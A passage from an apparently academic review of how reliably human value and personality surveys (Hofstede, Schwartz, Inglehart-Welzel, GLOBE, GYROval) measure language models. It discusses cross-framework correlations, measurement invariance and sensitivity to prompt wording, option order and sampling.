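Base models, which have learned only to continue text, failed completely. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones generally did better. The margins reveal overlap between traits that the convergent correlations alone do not. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the convergent correlations averaged 0.84 and the margin was 0.28, which implies that scores for different traits correlated at about 0.56 in absolute size, although the five traits are only weakly related in people. The study also found that Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores on the IPIP-NEO correlated at 0.74 with achievement and 0.73 with conformity, two values measured with a version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Both correlations were in the same direction as in the human findings.

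These are strong results for a narrow question. Both inventories use ratings of self-descriptions, so the comparison is nearer to reliability on Campbell and Fiske's continuum than a comparison with free text or behaviour would be. Each simulated respondent also had the same biography, introduction and answer format in both inventories, so a format that pushed answers upwards could do so in both and increase the agreement. The correlations across 1,250 prompts to GPT-4o indicate that scores on the two inventories change in similar ways when the prompt changes. They do not show that the inventories would rank the 18 models in the same order, or that GPT-4o has a personality when it is given no biography.

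Later work disputes the broader conclusion that such tests can validly measure a model's personality. In the review cited above, Lin reports that factor models derived from human answers fit language models' answers poorly, and that some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Lin also notes that text collected from the web contains the Big Five Inventory's items. A model may have learned from such text which statements people usually endorse together, and could reproduce the expected correlations from memory. The same objection applies to the World Values Survey and Hofstede's module, whose questions and country results have been public for decades.

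## How far the frameworks agree about human societies

Rival value surveys agree only partly about human societies, and how much they agree depends heavily on the dimension. Correlations across countries are about 0.7 for individualism and its counterparts but near zero for some other pairs, so no single number describes the agreement between, say, Hofstede's framework and Inglehart's. These correlations are a sensible upper limit for the agreement to expect when the surveys are given to language models, and much closer agreement would suggest a shared response style.

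### Individualism, autonomy and self-expression

The frameworks agree most closely on the relation between individuals and groups. *A Theory of Cultural Value Orientations* presents Schwartz's separate theory for comparing countries, which has seven orientations on three dimensions. One dimension contrasts "embedded" cultures, where people find meaning through their group and maintain its traditions, with "autonomous" cultures, where they pursue their own ideas and pleasures. The other two contrast hierarchy with egalitarianism, and mastery of one's surroundings with harmony. The contrast between embeddedness and autonomy seems very similar to Hofstede's between collectivism and individualism, and both resemble the survival/self-expression axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

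Inglehart and Oyserman (2004), in *Individualism, Autonomy and Self-Expression*, compared countries' mean scores on all three scales and found correlations of 0.62 to 0.70, averaging 0.66. The scales came from different kinds of samples, and Hofstede's data are about two decades older than the rest. All three used questionnaires, but the agreement cannot come from a shared sample or set of items.

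Inglehart and Oyserman also report that a single dimension accounts for 78% of the variation in the three scores. This adds little evidence of agreement because it largely restates the correlations between the scores. When three measures correlate at 0.66 on average, their main component has to account for about (1 + 2 × 0.66) / 3, or 77%, of the variation.

If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.66 means that the two scales will put a randomly chosen pair of countries in opposite orders about 27% of the time. Two language models could easily change places in the same way. However, Gerlach and Eriksson cite correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 between repeated uses of the early versions of Hofstede's own questionnaire, so the rival frameworks agree about individualism roughly as well as Hofstede's scales agree from one use to the next.

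Much of this agreement seems to reflect economic and social development. Inglehart and Oyserman found that the dimension common to the three scales correlates at 0.84 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health. If the three scales are equally related to one another and to the index, each correlates with it at about 0.74. The correlation between any two scales among equally developed countries would then be

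(0.66 − 0.74²) / (1 − 0.74²) ≈ 0.25

This is only a rough calculation, but it matters for models. They have no income or life expectancy, so the main reason the scales agree about countries may not apply to them. It could apply when a model plays people of many nationalities, because the model may have learned how residents of rich and poor countries typically answer.

### Overlapping and missing dimensions

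In *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018) tried to combine Hofstede's framework with Inglehart's. They started with 237 questions about attitudes from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and looked for those whose country averages correlated at 0.5 or more, in either direction, with at least one of Hofstede's dimensions. Only 26 did, and dropping those that covered too few countries or survey years left 15, including five that Hofstede had used for his own later dimensions.

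A factor analysis of the 15 questions across 63 countries produced three dimensions. One combines individualism with low power distance, another combines indulgence with short-term orientation, and the last corresponds to uncertainty avoidance. No masculinity dimension emerged, since only two questions correlated with masculinity, both weakly. Beugelsdijk and Welzel selected the questions for their resemblance to Hofstede's dimensions, so the three that emerged were to be expected, but the absence of masculinity is informative because the selection favoured finding it.

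Hofstede's own published scores overlap in the same way. Across 62 countries, power distance and individualism load on one factor at 0.85 and −0.87, so they are nearly opposite ends of the same dimension. Long-term orientation and indulgence load on another at 0.88 and −0.84. Power distance and individualism therefore have poor discriminant validity across countries, in the terms of the multitrait-multimethod test. Hofstede kept them apart because he considered them conceptually distinct, but if a model resembles Denmark on both, the two matches are not independent evidence of similarity.

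Some high correlations between the frameworks come from shared questions. Hofstede calculated his published scores for indulgence and long-term orientation from World Values Survey data. Indulgence correlates at 0.78 with national happiness and long-term orientation at −0.80 with national pride, but Hofstede used the happiness and pride questions to calculate those scores. Both questions are also among the ten map questions, and the Values Survey Module 2013 has its own items on happiness and pride. A model given both the module and the map questions therefore answers some questions twice in slightly different words, so agreement on those items is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity.

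### Rotated maps

Two maps can agree completely even if none of their axes match. Suppose one surveyor records how far north and east each town is, and another records how far north-east and south-east. Each of the first surveyor's axes is at 45 degrees to each of the second's. If the towns are spread evenly in all directions, every correlation between one surveyor's axis and the other's will be 0.71 in absolute size (the cosine of 45 degrees). A researcher who compared the axes one by one would see only moderate agreement, even though both maps put every town in the same place.

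Beugelsdijk and Welzel argue that Schwartz's framework and the Inglehart-Welzel map are related by a rotation of 45 degrees. Minkov and Kaasa (2024) disagree. In their view, the best-known models of national culture converge on two dimensions, and the Inglehart-Welzel map is a rotated and flipped version of this common map. They argue that Schwartz's model, however, has no dimension that separates East Asia from Latin America and Africa. If they are right, no rotation can make Schwartz's model match the common map, because part of the information is missing.

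Data from 47 countries favour Minkov and Kaasa. Rotating Inglehart's axes by 27 degrees maximises the correlation between autonomy and self-expression, at 0.82. Schwartz's contrast of hierarchy and mastery with egalitarianism and harmony has a correlation near zero with the traditional/secular-rational axis, before and after the rotation, although these axes should also match if the two maps differed only by a rotation. The frameworks therefore seem to share only one of their two dimensions.

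| Scales compared | Correlation across countries | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's individualism, Schwartz's autonomy and Inglehart's self-expression | 0.62 to 0.70 for each pair | Separate samples and questions |
| Hofstede's power distance and the dimension common to those three | −0.72 | Power distance also overlaps with Hofstede's individualism |
| Schwartz's autonomy and Inglehart's self-expression, after rotation | 0.82 | 47 countries; the highest value that any rotation gives |
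| Schwartz's hierarchy and mastery (versus egalitarianism and harmony) and Inglehart's traditional/secular-rational axis | Near 0 | 47 countries, with or without rotation |
| Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance and trust in other people | −0.53 | 65 countries; trust is one of the ten map questions |
| Hofstede's indulgence and happiness | 0.78 | 91 countries; the same question contributes to both frameworks |
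| Hofstede's long-term orientation and national pride | −0.80 | 90 countries; the same question contributes to both frameworks |
| Hofstede's masculinity and the 15 selected survey questions | Weak, and for only two questions | No clear counterpart on the map |

Hofstede's power distance is also defined similarly to Schwartz's hierarchy, and Hofstede's masculinity to Schwartz's mastery, but neither pair is exactly equivalent. For example, power distance includes subordinates' fear of contradicting a boss, but people can accept a hierarchy without fearing anyone.

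The choice of framework can change which countries are grouped together, even on the shared theme of individualism. *Values in the West* found that American samples gave more priority than West European ones to mastery, hierarchy and conservatism (Schwartz's earlier name for embeddedness), and less to egalitarianism, intellectual autonomy and harmony. The differences within the West, which researchers often treat as a single individualist group, were as large as those between the West and East Asia. So we can't tell from a model's high individualism score on Hofstede's scale whether it would be closer to the United States or to Western Europe on Schwartz's dimensions.

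*Are Hofstede's and Schwartz's value frameworks congruent?* compared 23 countries on all dimensions at once, using the same formula to calculate the distances between them under each framework. It also found that the two frameworks disagreed, as the two sets of distances were not congruent. The country nearest to a language model will probably depend on the framework as well.

### Uncertainty avoidance in Hofstede and GLOBE

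Dimensions with the same name can also produce conflicting scores. GLOBE adopted uncertainty avoidance from Hofstede, but across countries Hofstede's scores correlate negatively with GLOBE's "as is" scores and positively with its "should be" scores.

GLOBE's two versions of the scale correlate at −0.62, so Hofstede's scale could not have agreed well with both. If two scales correlate at r, no third scale can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both of them. Here the limit is √0.19, or about 0.44. The question is therefore which of GLOBE's versions, if either, measures what Hofstede measured.

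The two sides blamed each other's data for their disagreement. Mansour Javidan, Robert House and other members of the GLOBE team argued that Hofstede's results may reflect the concerns of one American company. Hofstede, in *What did GLOBE really measure*, argued that GLOBE's questions may not have measured what its researchers intended. When he reanalysed GLOBE's 18 scores, he found only five underlying factors, the largest of which correlated closely with national wealth.

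A difference in what the two scales measure explains the negative correlation better than either complaint. Hofstede's scale has a stress component, which includes nervousness at work, and a rule component, as Venaik and Brewer concluded in 2010 (cited in Beugelsdijk and Welzel). GLOBE's questions concern rules and order, such as whether society should have rules or laws to cover situations. In later data, Hofstede's two components do not appear to vary together across countries.

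In a country with effective laws and predictable institutions, people may live by many rules and feel little anxiety. Such a country would score high on GLOBE's "as is" measure of uncertainty avoidance and low on Hofstede's. Where institutions work badly, people may be anxious and want more order than they have. Their country would score low on GLOBE's "as is" measure but high on its "should be" measure and on Hofstede's. Beugelsdijk and Welzel's data fit this explanation. Countries that score high on Hofstede's measure tend to have little confidence in the justice system (the score correlates at 0.61 with low confidence) and little trust in other people.

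A model that scores high on uncertainty avoidance in Hofstede's module and low on GLOBE's "as is" scale would therefore match the human pattern. A researcher who expected the two scales to correlate positively because they share a name would wrongly conclude that the model was inconsistent.

### One theory, two instruments

All the correlations with Hofstede's dimensions so far use his published country scores. But researchers give language models the 2013 questionnaire, which has different items. Gerlach and Eriksson found that this questionnaire hardly reproduces the published scores. They also compared it with newer country scores from a meta-analysis of studies between 2000 and 2010, and found correlations of 0.41 for individualism and 0.14 for power distance.

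Gerlach and Eriksson attribute this to the survey items. Of the four current questions on power distance, only the one about having two bosses resembles an original item, and it also correlates most strongly with the published power distance scores, at 0.54. Their samples do not seem to be the cause. They measured their participants' autonomy values separately, and across 46 countries these correlated at 0.65 with the autonomy values of representative World Values Survey samples.

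The human data considerably lower the benchmark for models. Individualism on the 2013 questionnaire correlates at 0.23 with the published scores, which correlate at about 0.66 with autonomy and self-expression. If the questionnaire is related to the other frameworks only through what it shares with the published scores, the expected correlation is 0.23 × 0.66, or about 0.15. Finding almost no agreement between models' individualism on the 2013 questionnaire and their self-expression on the map is therefore roughly what we would expect from the human data.

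Schwartz's instruments agree better with each other. In 2001, Schwartz and several colleagues had Israeli students complete both the Schwartz Value Survey and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The multitrait-multimethod analysis supported convergent and discriminant validity for the ten values. *A Theory of Cultural Value Orientations* also reports that data from two instruments and 73 countries support the seven country-level orientations. Such comparisons isolate the effect of the instrument because the underlying theory stays the same.

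Some of Schwartz's country-level dimensions are nonetheless hard to measure in individuals. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) gave the Schwartz Value Survey to 11,160 businesspeople in 50 societies and calculated Cronbach's alpha within each society. The average was 0.81 for embeddedness, but 0.56 for intellectual autonomy and 0.51 for hierarchy. A national average can still be fairly precise, because individual errors partly cancel across hundreds of people. A model that answers the questionnaire once is more like a single respondent, so its hierarchy score could not correlate above about 0.71 (√0.51) with any other measure.

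### Countries and individuals

The frameworks agree less about individuals than about countries. Beckers and colleagues gave 762 people from a German online panel the Portrait Values Questionnaire, Inglehart's index of postmaterialism and Welzel's scale of self-expression values. People who scored high on postmaterialism or self-expression tended to value universalism and self-direction more, and tradition, conformity and security less. These are the directions the country-level results would suggest, but no correlation exceeded 0.4.

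Part of the difference is statistical, since one person's answers contain more random error than a national average. The respondents also all lived in Germany, which removes differences in national development. The associations themselves can also differ between individuals and countries. *Are individual level and country level value structures different* (2010) compared the value structures at the two levels, using Schwartz Value Survey data from 53 and 66 countries, and found them substantially similar but not identical.

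The right benchmark therefore depends on whether a study compares individuals, countries or models. If a model plays hundreds of people from one country, a correlation of 0.4 between frameworks would be at the top of the range that Beckers and colleagues found. If it plays average citizens of many countries, the country-level figure of 0.66 is a better benchmark. Neither figure applies directly to a comparison of 20 models without personas, though 0.66 is a generous upper limit.

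A researcher may compare a model's ranking of the ten values with a country's, rather than comparing how countries rank on one value. This can make agreement look too good. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that societies around the world largely rank the values in the same order. Benevolence is usually near the top and power near the bottom, and 83% of samples had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the common order. A model whose ranking correlates at 0.80 with Sweden's would probably do about as well with dozens of other countries.

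Schwartz and Bardi recommend comparing each society's value profile with a cross-cultural baseline rather than examining it in isolation. For a language model, this means subtracting the international average for each value from the model's score before looking for similar countries. Otherwise, two Schwartz instruments could appear to agree about a model's culture when both show only that it has the priorities most people have.

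### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

Country scores are comparable only if the questions work the same way in each country. Researchers call this measurement invariance, and they usually test it by describing each answer as

answer = a + b × value + error

Here b is how strongly the answer reflects the underlying value, and a is the answer expected from someone whose value is zero. If b differs between countries, the question is a better indicator of the value in some countries than in others. If a differs, people with the same values give different answers depending on their country, perhaps because agreeing is more polite in one than in another. A difference in country averages could then be due to politeness rather than cultural values.

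Relations between values differ between countries. The circular order of Schwartz's values is robust across cultures, according to *Relations between higher order basic values*, but the individual correlations vary. Rudnev, in *Relations between values vary with economic development*, reports that openness to change and self-enhancement correlate negatively in France and strongly positively in Slovakia, and that such differences depend on economic development. This does not prove that the questions mean different things in different countries, since the values themselves may be related differently. Still, a correlation found in one country may not hold in another, and even its sign may differ. Beckers and colleagues cite a similar finding by Welzel, that self-expression values went together with altruism and individualism only in countries where self-expression was already common.

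The dispute is sharpest over the World Values Survey. Boris Sokolov found that Welzel's index of emancipative values, which is closely related to the self-expression axis, lacks measurement invariance across countries. Welzel and several colleagues replied that tests of invariance are misleading. In a country where nearly everyone chooses the lowest option, answers vary little, so the correlations between questions shrink even if everyone understands the questions the same way. They prefer to judge country averages by whether the averages relate to outside facts, such as democracy, as the theory predicts. Bart Meuleman and other critics answered that such relationships cannot replace invariance, since a bias that grows with a country's wealth could also produce them.

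Independent surveys agree about individualism, which would be hard to explain if their questions meant entirely different things in different countries, so large differences between countries are probably real. Small differences are much less reliable. For example, GPT-4o's distances to Finland and Andorra differ by only 0.01 units, and even a slight bias in how people in either country answer would be enough to account for that gap.

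Welzel's defence is also harder to use for language models. Researchers can check whether countries with high self-expression scores are more democratic, but a model has no political institutions to compare with its score. They would have to compare the score with the model's behaviour in other tasks instead.

### Converting scores between frameworks

Some researchers doubt that scores from different frameworks can be compared at all. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores language models on the Inglehart-Welzel axes, calls the frameworks of Hofstede, Schwartz and Inglehart "mutually non-translatable". For example, it says that Schwartz's self-direction does not map directly onto the contrast between sacred and secular.

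In the human data, scores on one framework predict scores on another well enough to describe groups of countries, but are nearly useless for placing a single one. When two scales correlate at r, the best linear prediction of a country's score on one is r times its score on the other, with both in standard deviations from the mean, and the typical error is √(1 − r²). Hofstede's individualism and self-expression correlate at 0.66, so a country one standard deviation above average on individualism should be about 0.66 above average on self-expression, but the 95% range runs from −0.81 to 2.13. Even at a correlation of 0.82, it would run from −0.30 to 1.94.

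Self-direction is also a less clear-cut example than Didenko and colleagues suggest. Among 46,444 individuals, Schwartz's contrast between conservation and openness to change, which includes self-direction, correlates positively with both of Inglehart's dimensions, though it doesn't match either one-to-one. Their claim is much closer to the truth for masculinity, which has no counterpart on Inglehart's map.

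Researchers can use several frameworks together without converting their scores. Smith, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Cultural Values, Sources of Guidance, and their Relevance to Managerial Behavior*, used dimensions from Hofstede, Schwartz and the management researcher Fons Trompenaars to predict whose guidance managers in 47 countries rely on. They combined the frameworks because sampling, translation and the passage of time introduce errors into every multinational survey. The values strongly predicted managers' reliance on guidance from above or below them in the organisation, but predicted reliance on peers less well.

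A conversion that works for countries may still fail for language models. The regression would apply to models only if their scores on the two scales were related in the same way as countries' scores, and much of the relation among countries seems to come from their levels of development. To convert models' scores, a researcher would have to estimate the relation from many models' answers to both surveys.

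## Evidence from repeating and rewording one survey

A survey that gives different results each time researchers use it on the same model can't agree closely with any other survey, because the random variation in its scores is unrelated to the other survey's scores. If two surveys measure dispositions that correlate at 0.66 but each has a reliability of only 0.50, their scores will correlate at about 0.33. A researcher could easily mistake this low correlation for a disagreement between the theories behind the surveys.

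Rerunning an identical prompt is the easiest test of reliability. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered two survey questions ten times as simulated respondents. Reliability was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. Rewording the prompt is a harder test. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares pairs of answers to the same wording of factual questions with pairs of answers to different wordings. Different wordings produced more disagreement about the correct answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, Qwen-3 8B's disagreement rate was 6.6% with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. A survey that seems reliable when rerun may therefore be much less reliable when reworded.

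### Seeds, wordings and tone on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad measured both kinds of variation for the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. They gave 12 models each question with 30 different opening lines: ten neutral ones, ten friendly ones and ten that they call combative. A friendly line invites the model to share its honest thoughts, while a combative one tells it to answer directly and decisively. They also repeated one neutral version ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated

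noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 opening lines, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. For example, Gemma2-2B's answers about the importance of God, on a scale from 1 to 10, had standard deviations of 1.62 across seeds and 1.52 across opening lines. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.90, so the ratio is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90, or 1.65.

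After refusals, 117 of the 120 pairs of model and question remained. The median ratio was 0.87, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 pairs (42%) and 2 in 14 pairs. Medians varied widely between models, and larger models were not always more stable. The median was 0.00 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B but 1.14 for GPT-4o and 1.65 for Yi-6B. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT-7B on the justifiability of abortion, but it rests on only five usable answers across seeds and nine across opening lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratios are probably too low, because its interface has no seed setting and Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its seed variation as zero.

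The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, so the result depends on which models are in the study. Adding several models that answer alike would raise every ratio for that question without making any model less stable. Wide differences between models can also hide instability. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always answered 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first with 25 of the 29 other opening lines. Claude's ratio was still only 0.57 because the models disagree so much on this question. Finding the country nearest to a model requires comparing the noise with the distances between countries, not with the spread between models.

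A ratio of 1 is a lenient threshold if the numerator is the standard deviation of all the noise. A ratio of R then corresponds to a reliability of 1 / (1 + R²), so a ratio of 1 means a reliability of only 0.50, and reaching the usual 0.70 requires a ratio below about 0.65. But the numerator adds two standard deviations, which overestimates the noise and makes the threshold stricter. Independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which would lower Gemma2-2B's ratio from 1.65 to 1.17. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum deliberately as an upper bound.

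More importantly, the ratio describes a single answer, and researchers rarely use just one answer to place a model on the map. Averaging over n independent wordings divides the noise by √n. With ten wordings, Gemma2-2B's ratio would fall from 1.65 to 0.52, and of all 117 ratios only AceGPT-7B's 5.56 would remain clearly above 1. Averaging would also help in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which concerns the usefulness of replies rather than values. With one response per model, its measure of a model's advantage on a particular prompt had a reliability of 0.48, and averaging five responses would raise this to 0.82.

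But averaging removes only the effects that differ from one wording to the next. Ten neutral opening lines share a tone, so their average keeps whatever effect the tone has, and adding more neutral lines would not reduce it. When Nguyen and Ahmad averaged the ten lines within each tone, a change of tone still moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Across the models, both the friendly and the combative tone tended to shift positions towards self-expression and secular-rational values. The largest shift is comparable to distances between countries. Some of the movement may be a reasonable response to a different request, since a model told to be decisive has reason to choose an end of the scale.

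Rewording a survey to make it easier for models to answer can make it less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to avoid refusals by AceGPT-7B, and the median ratio for this question was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own wording.

### Answer options, rating scales and roles

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested changes in format on five models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from a collection based on the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls. In one test they reversed the order of the answer options, and in another they asked for the full text of the chosen option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15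 countries.

The models are considerably unstable. Each question had four options, so one step is a third of the scale, and an average shift of 0.114 amounts to moving one step on about a third of the questions. But the benchmark may make the models look worse than they are, because a country's answer is an average of many people, whose individual inconsistencies largely cancel out. One person answering the same questions in two formats might shift by more than 0.114.

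Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, gave Hofstede's Values Survey Module to six models, each playing 54 people of different nationalities, ages and genders. When they shuffled the answer options, most models' average answers to the 24 questions stayed highly correlated with the originals, but the scores on the six cultural dimensions diverged. For Qwen-14b-chat, the gap between the original and shuffled scores was slightly larger than the typical difference between the nine human populations. Hofstede's formulas use large weights, so small changes in the answers can produce large changes in the scores.

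Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences without asking about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters under different conditions. In the table below, larger numbers mean larger effects, and bold marks effects significant at the 1% level. The two middle columns use a different formula from the two outer columns, so effect sizes can be compared only within each of these pairs.

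| Dimension | Rating letters together or separately | Scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | Role given to the model | With or without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | **0.069** | **0.293** | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | **0.168** | **0.088** | 0.064 | **0.487** |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | **0.067** | **0.367** | **0.770** |
| Masculinity | **0.076** | 0.031 | 0.088 | **0.283** |
| Power distance | 0.025 | **0.046** | 0.106 | 0.015 |
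| Uncertainty avoidance | **0.102** | 0.043 | **0.338** | 0.298 |

Thirteen of the 24 effects are significant at this level. The largest was the effect of asking for reasons on long-term orientation, while the number of points on the scale had small effects throughout. The effects of the role are harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues regard switching between the three roles (hiring manager, job applicant and career coach) as a trivial change, but their hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". Such a manager might sensibly prefer a letter with a long-term outlook, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. Preferences between letters may also reflect how well GPT-4o rewrote them rather than their cultural content.

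#### Predicting some dimensions from others

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues tested whether a model's resemblance to a culture on a few dimensions predicts its resemblance on the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. They clustered the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by their scores on every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance agreement.

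With few dimensions, the index was close to chance for both the models and the human data. With most of the dimensions, it rose above 0.8 for both. The low values are therefore not evidence of a defect in the models. Hofstede intended most of his dimensions to describe separate things, and countries that are similar on one often differ on another. Nor does a high index with many dimensions prove coherence, because a set of five dimensions includes five of the six that define the clusters it has to reproduce. When the countries are divided among models, two countries may also end up in one cluster because the same model simulated both.

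The test establishes that researchers should not generalise from a match on a few dimensions. A model or country that resembles Japan on two of Hofstede's dimensions could resemble almost any country on the other four.

#### Neutral options and national personas

Answer options can determine whether a model shows a preference at all. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for all pairs of 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included one.

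They conclude that the format had largely created the preference. However, they presented every pair in both orders, which should have cancelled out a simple habit of choosing the first or second option. Neither format alone can show whether GPT-4o has a weak preference that a neutral option conceals or has learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer.

Finally, Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries. With a standard instruction, the distance between models and humans was 6.14 times the distance between humans of different countries. With an automatically optimised prompt, it was 1.94 times. Comparing single answers with national averages again makes the models look less human, but changing only the prompt cut the ratio to about a third.

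### Stable rankings in GYROval

Didenko and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with GYROval. Its 224 short scenarios each offer two legitimate courses of action. A model's score is the share of its replies that are emancipative rather than obedient on one axis, and secular rather than sacred on the other. The scenarios cover every combination of seven topics, eight aspects of the two axes and four roles, in which the model gives advice, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models in English, and 11 of them also in Russian and at a second temperature.

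They ranked the models separately under each condition and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m² (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of the models' rank totals from their mean. The full formula also corrects for ties. W is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 1/m when they are random, so the same W is weaker evidence of agreement with two rankings than with seven.

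| What varies | Rankings | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Average W by chance | W that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Language | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

All eight values are well above chance, but the agreement between roles and between topics is moderate. On the secular axis, the average correlation between two rankings of the models was 0.35 when the role changed and 0.41 when the topic changed. Part of the disagreement comes from each role and topic having its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimate that even perfectly stable models would reach only 0.56 for roles and 0.44 for topics. On this axis, therefore, the role clearly affected the ranking, while the topic made little difference.

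The ranking is also much more stable at the ends than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, but T-lite, a Russian model, for example, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on the secular axis. GYROval can therefore identify the most and least emancipative models on its own scenarios, but the order of the rest is uncertain.

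#### How scores move while ranks hold

The scores themselves were far from stable. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option in 80% of replies when judging someone else's behaviour but in 57% when acting as an agent. Across topics, the average ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family. A score can be written as

score = overall average + model effect + condition effect + interaction

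The condition effect is the amount a role or topic adds to every model's score, so it doesn't change the models' order. Only the interaction, the part specific to one model under one condition, can do that. Roles affected some models more than others, which is why models with similar scores change places. DeepSeek v3.2's emancipative score varied by only 0.07 between roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 0.46.

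*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, distinguishes relative error from absolute error. Relative error includes only what changes the order of the scores, while absolute error also includes shifts that affect every score. Rankings can be compared as long as the relative error is small. Naming the country nearest to a model requires the absolute error to be small too, and a shift of a fifth of the scale from one role to another would make that very difficult.

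The same approach can be extended to entire instruments. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) proposes dividing the variation specific to a combination of model, instrument and outcome by the sum of that variation and the variation that a model shows across all instruments. A result near 1 would mean that the measured preference reflects the pairing of model and instrument rather than the model itself. Didenko and colleagues have not yet analysed GYROval this way.

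#### The order of the options

A stable bias can also produce stable rankings. GYROval always presented the two options in the same order, and the option that raises the score was second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score high in every role, topic and language.

The bias would not have to be extreme to produce scores like the real models', which range from 0.55 to 0.84. If the same proportion holds for all the scenarios, a model with no cultural leaning that chose the second option 60% of the time would score 0.58, and one that chose it 90% of the time would score 0.83. The second option was also slightly longer on average and more cautiously worded, so a preference for longer or more hedged answers would have a similar effect.

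Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study with both orders found no substantial effect, but the number of scenarios, the models and the size of the effects are missing from their records. Position alone cannot explain the scores, because a model that chose only by position would score about the same as a judge and as an agent. But this only shows that the part of the scores that changes between roles reflects the content. The part that stays the same, on which the ranking depends, could still be a preference for the second option. Presenting each scenario in both orders would separate the two explanations but double the number of prompts, and Didenko and colleagues plan to do this for some of the models.

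#### Comparison with the less favourable studies

GYROval used a single prompt template and did not test rewording, so its results do not contradict Nguyen and Ahmad's. It also averages over about 112 scenarios per axis, while the map relies on ten questions in total, so random variation in individual answers affects GYROval's scores much less.

Using scenarios may also make results more consistent. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), results varied across five versions of each prompt by 9.3% on Schwartz's 40-item portrait questionnaire (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), but decisions in scenarios varied by only 2.5%. Reasoning first left five models' choices unchanged in 90% to 97% of GYROval's cases, whereas asking for reasons greatly changed some of the cover-letter ratings. The language of the survey also had little effect on GYROval's scores, but in an earlier study by Didenko's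 team, which used single questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, changing the language often made more difference than changing the model. The two studies used different frameworks, questions and models, so it is not yet clear which of these accounts for the improvement.

A stable ranking of models also differs from ipsative stability, which means that one model keeps its own values in the same order. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measures ipsative stability by checking whether a model's ranking of the ten Schwartz values stays the same when the topic of a preceding conversation changes. Didenko and colleagues cite correlations of 0.17 to 0.84 from this study for models without an assigned persona. They did not test ipsative stability themselves, so a model could keep its rank among other models in GYROval while its own priorities change.

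### Single answers, sampled answers and the links between them

The way researchers obtain each answer can also change how closely a model resembles a country. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) asked four small open models 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. The models either gave a number directly or explained their reasoning first. The paper also compared greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word, with repeated random sampling. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' answers in English and the average American answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

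| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

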